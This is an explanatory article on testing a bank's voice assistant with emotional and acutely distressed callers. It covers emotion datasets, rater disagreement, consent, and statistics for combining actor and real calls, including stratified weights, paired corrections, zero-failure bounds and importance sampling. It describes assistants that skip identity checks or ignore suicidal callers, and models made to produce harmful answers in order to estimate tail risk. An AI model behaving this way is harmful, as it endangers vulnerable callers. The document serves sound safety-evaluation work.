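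The MSP-Podcast team ran separate searches for particular emotions and combined many recognizers so that no single one would determine the results. But several of those recognizers were trained on recordings of actors, including those in CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, so they may have selected real speech that sounds like acting. If so, the collection has too much loud, obvious anger and too little of the tight, quiet kind. Comparing the angry turns found by the search with the 538 in the unsearched set could test this.

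This bias is especially bad for testing because the search tool and the system under test may have the same weakness. If both miss quiet anger, the test will leave out the calls on which the system fails. Testers should therefore include some randomly chosen calls and record which search found each of the others.

### Most emotion is weak or mixed

Even when the Belfast team found strong emotion, it was rarely a clear case of one emotion. Anger and sadness, for example, often came together.

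People also try to hide feelings that might be unwelcome. Douglas-Cowie and colleagues observed that the emotion often shows as a flaw in the attempt, such as a smile that is too fixed or a catch in a voice meant to sound unconcerned. Many earlier collections contained only a few clear emotions. The team thought this made sense only if researchers could work out everything in between from those extremes, which they called the "benign interpolation hypothesis". They doubted it because someone trying not to sound angry doesn't just sound like a quieter version of someone furious.

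Lists of emotions can also leave out what speakers commonly feel. Greasley, Sherrard and Waterman (2000) thought limiting people's answers made research on emotional speech less valid, so in *Emotion in language and speech* they had 158 people label 89 natural clips in their own words before giving them a standard list. When MSP-Podcast's raters chose "other" as the main emotion, they most often typed "confused", "excited" or "concerned". People who call a bank about a missing payment are probably confused or concerned at least as often as they are furious.

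An assistant that handles calm and furious callers safely may still fail with someone who is worried, slightly annoyed and trying to be polite, so a test set needs to include callers like that.

### Raters disagree

Some disagreement among raters is just carelessness. MSP-Podcast's builders first paid people online to rate the clips. In 2021 they suspected bots, because someone was taking the jobs the moment they appeared and some batches came back with every clip labeled "happy". They eventually threw out 44,968 ratings from 430 workers. Students they had trained and tested supplied about two thirds of the final 1.45 million ratings.

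The students got weekly reports on how well they agreed with each other. Those who agreed too little had to practice on clips where the others had agreed on an answer and they had given a different one. This catches careless raters, but it may also teach a student who hears something real to stop reporting it.

Raters still disagreed after all this. A clip's official label is the emotion that got the most votes, so two votes out of five are enough if the other three go to three different emotions. Even under this lenient rule, 18% of the clips in the whole collection have no winning emotion.

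Agreement also depends on how researchers choose the clips. Kappa, the usual measure, is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.41 for the whole collection, 0.29 for the test set made without the search, and 0.51 for the test set with equal numbers of each emotion. Busso and colleagues attribute the low figure to the large amount of neutral speech, which people find harder to judge, and the high one to the balance of emotions. Kappa also tends to fall when one answer is very common, because chance agreement rises. The balanced set has another advantage because every clip in it has a winning label.

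Researchers often drop the disputed clips. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes* (2026) predicted scores for how positive, active and dominant a speaker sounds. Disputed clips have these scores too, but the paper used only clips with one of the eight main labels. The same rule would remove 19% of the clips in the final version of MSP-Podcast. Dropping disputed clips makes the remaining ones easier than real calls, as keeping only the clearest acted anger would.

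Builders can get usable labels without dropping disputed clips. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) models raters individually, starting with 1,998 people who had each rated at least 30 of the podcast clips. More simply, builders of a test set can keep the disputed clips, store every vote, and report the system's failure rate on those clips separately.

### Context can change the label

MSP-Podcast's raters hear a few seconds of speech without knowing what came before. They may take a naturally loud speaker for an angry one, or miss the sarcasm in "that's just great". The previous clip they rated may also affect their answer, and the team has published the time of every rating so that others can study this.

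The Belfast team chose clips of 10 to 60 seconds, long enough to show how an emotion developed, and played some of them with only the picture or only the sound. In the early results, people could tell the emotions apart well from the picture alone but poorly from the sound alone. This suggests that a voice alone can leave the emotion unclear, though it doesn't show how much hearing the preceding conversation would help. Phone listeners can't see the caller's face, so what the caller has already said may matter more.

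For *MSP-Conversation*, Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues (2026) had raters hear speech in context, adjusting their scores continuously as they listened to more than 70 hours of conversation. The recordings come from the same podcasts as MSP-Podcast, and 12,561 of that collection's turns overlap with them. Researchers can therefore compare how people rate the same speech with and without the rest of the conversation, which would be better evidence than the Belfast result.

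In a test set, both the raters and the system should get the earlier part of the call along with each clip.

### Keep the speakers apart

A recognizer trained on clips of a speaker can do well on that speaker's test clips without recognizing emotion. For example, if the host of an angry political podcast is in both the training and the test data, the recognizer may learn to associate the host's voice with the label "anger" and get the host's test clips right for that reason.

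Keeping the same speakers out of both the training and test data takes a lot of work when the recordings come from the internet. For MSP-Podcast, people listened to each turn in its original podcast to identify the speaker. Others then compared all of a speaker's turns with a 30-second sample of that person's voice. Some speakers remained unknown, and the team put most of their turns in the training data, so a few of these speakers may also appear in the test sets. The test sets also share some speakers with each other, so the team tells researchers never to train on any test set.

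Busso and colleagues don't measure how much scores would rise if the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data. Outsiders usually can't find out whose voices a large audio-language model was trained on, and public podcasts are an obvious source of training data. The safest test recordings are therefore of people whose voices the developers have never had, with all of each person's recordings kept in either the training set or the test set.

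### Consent and privacy

Published podcasts avoid the problem of secret recording, but a license to copy a recording doesn't mean the speaker consented to every later use. About 91% of the podcasts in MSP-Podcast have a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse them if they credit the source. A guest on such a podcast may never have seen the license, and probably didn't expect strangers to rate how angry or sad they sounded.

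Emotional speech recordings can later be used for other purposes. *NaturalVoices* (2025) prepared the podcasts for voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. *SPARC* (2026) used transcripts from that collection to study whether people can be recognized from what they say. MSP-Podcast replaces speakers' names with numbers, but this gives limited protection when the original episodes are public.

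It is also hard to withdraw a recording once others have copied it. The MSP-Podcast team had not saved the license details of 40 podcasts, and when they went back to check, the podcasts were no longer online. Clips from those podcasts are still in the collection, with the license marked "unknown". Nobody knows whether the owners took the podcasts down because they regretted publishing them or for another reason.

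Other builders share less. *SwissGPC v1.0* (2025), a collection of Swiss German podcasts, provides links and download software instead of the audio, which couldn't be released because of licensing concerns. If an owner removes a podcast, it disappears from the collection too. This respects the owner's decision, but later researchers can't repeat a test exactly. Juslin and colleagues asked for existing collections but couldn't get some of them because of copyright and privacy rules, and they received only part of the Belfast recordings.

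A bank's customers never published their calls, so the bank would need their permission to use the recordings in a test. The angriest customers may be the least willing to give permission.

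## How can staged and natural inputs be combined in one test set?

Few of the bank's callers are acutely distressed, and some of those who are won't let the bank use their recordings. A test of how the assistant treats them therefore needs staged calls as well as natural ones. Both can go into one test set if the bank knows how common each kind of call is and records where each test call came from. The bank's numbers below are invented, but the calculations work the same with measured ones.

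### Planning the test

The bank could forecast the share of calls after launch on which the assistant's reply is unsafe, since a claim like "The assistant is safe with distressed callers" is too vague to compare with what happens later. It has to define "unsafe" clearly enough that two graders would usually agree. The definition might include skipping the identity check, promising a refund that may never come, and ignoring a caller who mentions suicide. In every call, graders judge the assistant's first reply after the caller has explained the problem. This keeps test calls and real calls comparable, but the forecast doesn't cover failures later in the call.

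The bank also needs to know what share of its callers are in each emotional state. Its staff take a random sample of 20,000 recorded calls to the existing phone line. Listeners judge that 90% of the callers are calm, 9% upset and 1% acutely distressed. These shares may change once a machine answers, since people may be less patient with it or hide less from it.

The staff randomly choose 1,000 calm calls and 1,000 upset ones from these recordings, including calls that the listeners found hard to label. They play each call to the assistant up to the point where it should reply.

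The sample contains only about 200 acutely distressed callers. Letting an untested assistant talk to more such people could harm them, so the bank hires actors. It randomly picks 1,000 other distressed calls for which it has written notes but no usable recording. Actors learn each situation from the notes and improvise the call. They also re-create the 200 recorded calls in the same way, so the bank can pair each real caller with an actor in the same situation.

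### From three groups to one rate

These are the results without the pairs:

| Kind of caller | Share of real calls | Source of test calls | Tests | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | Real callers | 1,000 | 2 |
| Upset | 9% | Real callers | 1,000 | 15 |
| Acutely distressed | 1% | Actors | 1,000 | 80 |

Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real calls, as in the bank's first example, gives a stratified estimate. With w for that share, p for the group's failure rate in the test and n for its number of tests, the standard error of the estimate is

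√( Σ w² × p(1 − p) / n )

The estimate is 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.09 × 1.5% + 0.01 × 8.0% ≈ 0.40%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. The plain average of the 3,000 tests is 3.2%, about eight times as high, because acutely distressed callers make up a third of the test but only 1% of real calls.

Most of the uncertainty (93% of the squared standard error) comes from the calm callers. The assistant failed with only two of them, but that number could easily have been zero or four, and calm callers make up 90% of real calls.

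Moving tests to the calm group therefore reduces the error. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best way to split a fixed number of tests is in proportion to each group's w × √(p(1 − p)). The bank doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but a small pilot test can give rough estimates. The table compares four ways to divide 3,000 tests, with standard errors in percentage points.

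| Calm / upset / distressed tests | Error of overall rate | Error of distressed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| 2,700 / 270 / 30 (the real shares) | 0.11 | 5.0 |
| 2,240 / 609 / 151 (Neyman's split) | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 1,540 / 420 / 1,040 | 0.12 | 0.8 |

Neyman's split is best for estimating the overall failure rate, but the bank may still want many more distressed calls than it provides. A test set with the same share of distressed calls as real traffic would contain only 30 of them. An assistant that fails on 8% of such calls would have about a 1 in 12 chance of handling all 30 without a failure.

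Some failures also do more harm than others. If the bank considers one unsafe reply to an acutely distressed caller as harmful as ten to other callers, Neyman's rule gives the split in the last row. That split estimates both rates more precisely than the equal split because it moves tests out of the upset group, where they added the least precision.

### Correcting for the actors

Weighting corrects the selection error, but the 8% still describes how the assistant treats actors. The 200 pairs show whether it treats real callers the same way:

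| | Unsafe with real caller | Safe with real caller |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe with actor** | 14 | 2 |
| **Safe with actor** | 6 | 178 |

The assistant failed with 16 of the 200 actors (8%) and 20 of the 200 real callers (10%). Because there were two false alarms and six missed failures, the actors' rate is too low by (6 − 2)/200, or 2 percentage points. The corrected rate for distressed callers is therefore 10%.

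Checking only for false alarms would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. A tester who replayed only the 16 failures with real callers would have found that two were false alarms and lowered the rate from 8% to 7%. Missed failures can be common. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated users for search systems, a simulator got a relevant result on 57% of the turns where real users found none.

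The general formula for the correction is

corrected rate = average staged result + average of (natural result − staged result) over the pairs

where a failure counts as 1 and a safe reply as 0. With N staged tests and n separate pairs, the standard error is

√( variance of staged results / N + variance of the differences / n )

Here the standard error of the combined estimate is √(0.0736/1,000 + 0.0396/200), or 1.6 points. The 200 real calls alone would give the same 10% with a standard error of 2.1 points. Matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 330 real calls, so adding the actors' calls improved precision as much as adding about 130 real ones would have.

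The gain depends on how often the members of a pair agree. If there had been 8 false alarms and 12 missed failures, the correction would still be 2 points, but the standard error would rise to 2.4 points, higher than with the real calls alone. The bank therefore needs to report both counts, not just their difference.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). They mostly use it when a program can label a huge number of items but people can check only a few. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

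A later version multiplies the staged results by a number λ everywhere in the formula. λ is usually between 0, which gives the staged tests no influence, and 1, which counts them fully. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies PPI to automatic scoring of language models' output, notes that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, even if the automatic scores are biased. When the pairs often disagree, a smaller λ reduces the error that the staged results add. In the example with 20 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.36, which lowers the standard error from 2.4 to 2.0 points, barely better than having no actors.

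The closest published parallel to the bank's test comes from robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a robot arm picks up and puts down various objects. They combined 60 real trials, each paired with a simulation of the same object and position, with up to 700 further simulations. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter. For another robot policy tested from easy starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

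Extra simulations also stopped helping eventually, because the 60 pairs limited how precisely the researchers could measure the simulator's error. Likewise, the bank's standard error for distressed callers couldn't fall below 1.4 points without more pairs, even with unlimited actors.

The bank should correct each kind of caller separately, and each assistant separately if it is choosing between two. Mozer shows that using one average correction for two groups leaves the estimated difference between them biased whenever the prediction errors differ between the groups, and that collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this bias. Among the voice assistants tested on both human and synthetic questions, a shared correction would have overrated VITA, which did much worse with human speech, and underrated the rest.

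The pairs must also be a random sample of the situations that the actors portray. The bank's plan is weakest here, because the 200 recordings come only from callers who gave permission. If the most desperate callers refused, and the assistant treats them worst, the 2-point correction is too small. The bank can partly check this by comparing the notes on the 200 recorded calls with the notes on the other 1,000, for example on how often callers mentioned suicide or eviction.

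Adding more kinds of staged input is no substitute for the pairs. If actors, a speech program and a simulated caller all give a failure rate near 8%, they may share an error. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines this problem in simulated opinion surveys and concludes that any correction needs checking against human answers. The bank also can't pool staged and natural results as if they were the same. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) warns that treating synthetic and real training examples as interchangeable leaves an error that persists unless nearly all the synthetic data is removed.

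The correction raises the bank's overall forecast only slightly, from 0.395% to 0.415%. It mainly changes the forecast for distressed callers.

### When no test fails

If a group has no failures, the standard error formula wrongly gives an error of zero, so a different calculation is needed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

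Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group, if n is the size of the subgroup. This matters for a test set with unequal weights. Suppose all 3,000 of the bank's tests had been safe. Only 1,000 of them would be tests of calm callers, so the failure rate for calm callers could be as high as 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Calm callers make up 90% of real calls, so the bound on the overall rate is about 0.27%. Using all 3,000 tests as n would give 0.1%, which is too low.

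The rule also assumes independent tests. If ten actors each record 100 calls, the bank has less evidence than 1,000 different callers would provide, because an assistant that handles an actor's voice once will probably handle it again. A bound calculated from actors' calls also applies only to actors, so the bank would still need pairs to learn how often real callers trigger failures that the actors don't.

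Clean results are good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur calculates that 299 clean tests are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at the usual 5% risk of error. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Kaur also compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely for the worse model as for the better one.

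A well-designed staged attack can provide much more evidence per test than an ordinary prompt. In an example from Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and one failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts. But an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

### Testing where failures are likely

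There are ways to estimate rare failure rates without millions of tests. Importance sampling deliberately tests the inputs most likely to cause failures, then gives each failure a weight equal to

how likely the input is in real use / how likely it was in the test

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to school math problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take ten million ordinary tests. But the failures clustered. On one kind of problem, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers' program started with random problems, identified which values appeared in the failures, made those values more common, and repeated the process. In the best case, this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156.

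The researchers could calculate the weights exactly because they had generated the problems themselves. Nobody knows how likely a particular phone call is, but the bank can still use the idea within its 20,000 recordings, where it controls the chance of choosing each call. For example, a program that uses little compute might flag 5% of the calm calls as risky. If the flagged calls contain three quarters of the assistant's failures with calm callers, testing 500 flagged and 500 unflagged calls and then reweighting the results is as precise as testing about 1,800 randomly chosen calm calls.

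Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, skewed the model's answers instead of the inputs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They also showed that testing each request only once can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

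The method requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that buys its assistant may not have. Small changes in wording also shifted the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one sentence is of little use for predicting the chance of harm when the next caller words it differently.

Skewed sampling can give badly wrong estimates when the test contains too few of some kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the weights then become enormous. Suppose whispering callers make up 1% of real calls but only 0.01% of the test. Each whispered call then has a weight of 100. Most tests of 3,000 calls would contain none, so the estimate would ignore whispering. If a test did include one, a failure on that call would raise the estimated failure rate by 3.3 points. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing some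 ordinary random inputs into the skewed sample.

Another approach extrapolates from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high they will get among up to 1,000 times as many queries. This can work even if no test fails. But the forecast may be inaccurate if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out. The same paper warns that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test, so the bank should connect the assistant to a copy of the payment system.

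### Freezing the forecast and checking it

Before launch, the bank should write down its forecast of 0.42% overall and 10% for acutely distressed callers, along with the group definitions, grading instructions and formulas. It should also decide how large an error would make it distrust the test. Otherwise the bank could easily explain away a bad result later, or change the definition of "unsafe" until the result matches the forecast.

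OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a useful example to follow. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their categories, scoring rule and statistical tests, and measured real conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. They later found that they had copied one of the previous model's failure rates as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268. The mistake favored their method, and correcting it raised the p-value for their main comparison from 0.20 to 0.66. They published both versions.

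The results also suggest that failures involving distressed users may be hard to forecast. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies in the emotional reliance category, but the real rate was 32.1. For mental health, it predicted 3.1 and the real rate was 5.2.

After launch, the bank grades a random sample of, say, 10,000 real calls in the same way and compares the results group by group, because the overall rate alone could hide a serious problem. If distressed callers make up 2% of calls instead of 1%, the overall failure rate will be about 0.51%. If their share is still 1% but the assistant fails with 20% of them instead of 10%, it will be about 0.52%. Both figures are within one standard error of the forecast, but the two problems need different remedies. If distressed callers are more common than expected, the bank needs new weights and more staff to take over those calls.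 If the assistant fails with them more often than expected, the actors and the pairs were misleading, and the bank needs better test calls as well as a safer assistant.

The bank should act on a dangerous reply without waiting for this comparison. A single call in which the assistant ignores a suicidal customer is enough reason to intervene.

### What a test report should disclose

Readers of a test report can't judge a failure rate without knowing where the inputs came from. Kaur notes that the rate depends on the attack or test procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling as well as on the model, so changing any of these can change the number while the model stays the same. Mozer similarly asks researchers who use PPI to report how they sampled as explicitly as they report their models. For the bank, a useful disclosure could fit in a short table:

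| What to disclose | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Unsafe first replies on 0.42% of calls (standard error 0.13 points), and with 10% of acutely distressed callers (1.6 points) |
| Origin of inputs | 2,200 recordings of real callers, and 1,200 calls that actors improvised from notes on real calls |
| Selection | Random within each group, but without callers who refused permission |
| Real shares | 90%, 9% and 1%, from 20,000 calls answered by people |
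| Pairs | 200, with 14 shared failures, 2 false alarms and 6 missed failures |
| Grading | The definition of "unsafe", who graded, and how often graders agreed |
| Discarded tests | How many recordings and acted calls the staff dropped, and why |
| Changes | The date of the forecast and every later correction |

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes "recipe cards" for customized models, which report how many times the developers ran the training (including discarded runs), how many runs fell short, and an upper bound on the chance of another such failure. It makes sense to report discarded test inputs too, since they are easy to leave out. If the bank's staff dropped 300 acted calls because the distress was hard to hear, a reader who knows this can ask for the assistant's results on those calls.
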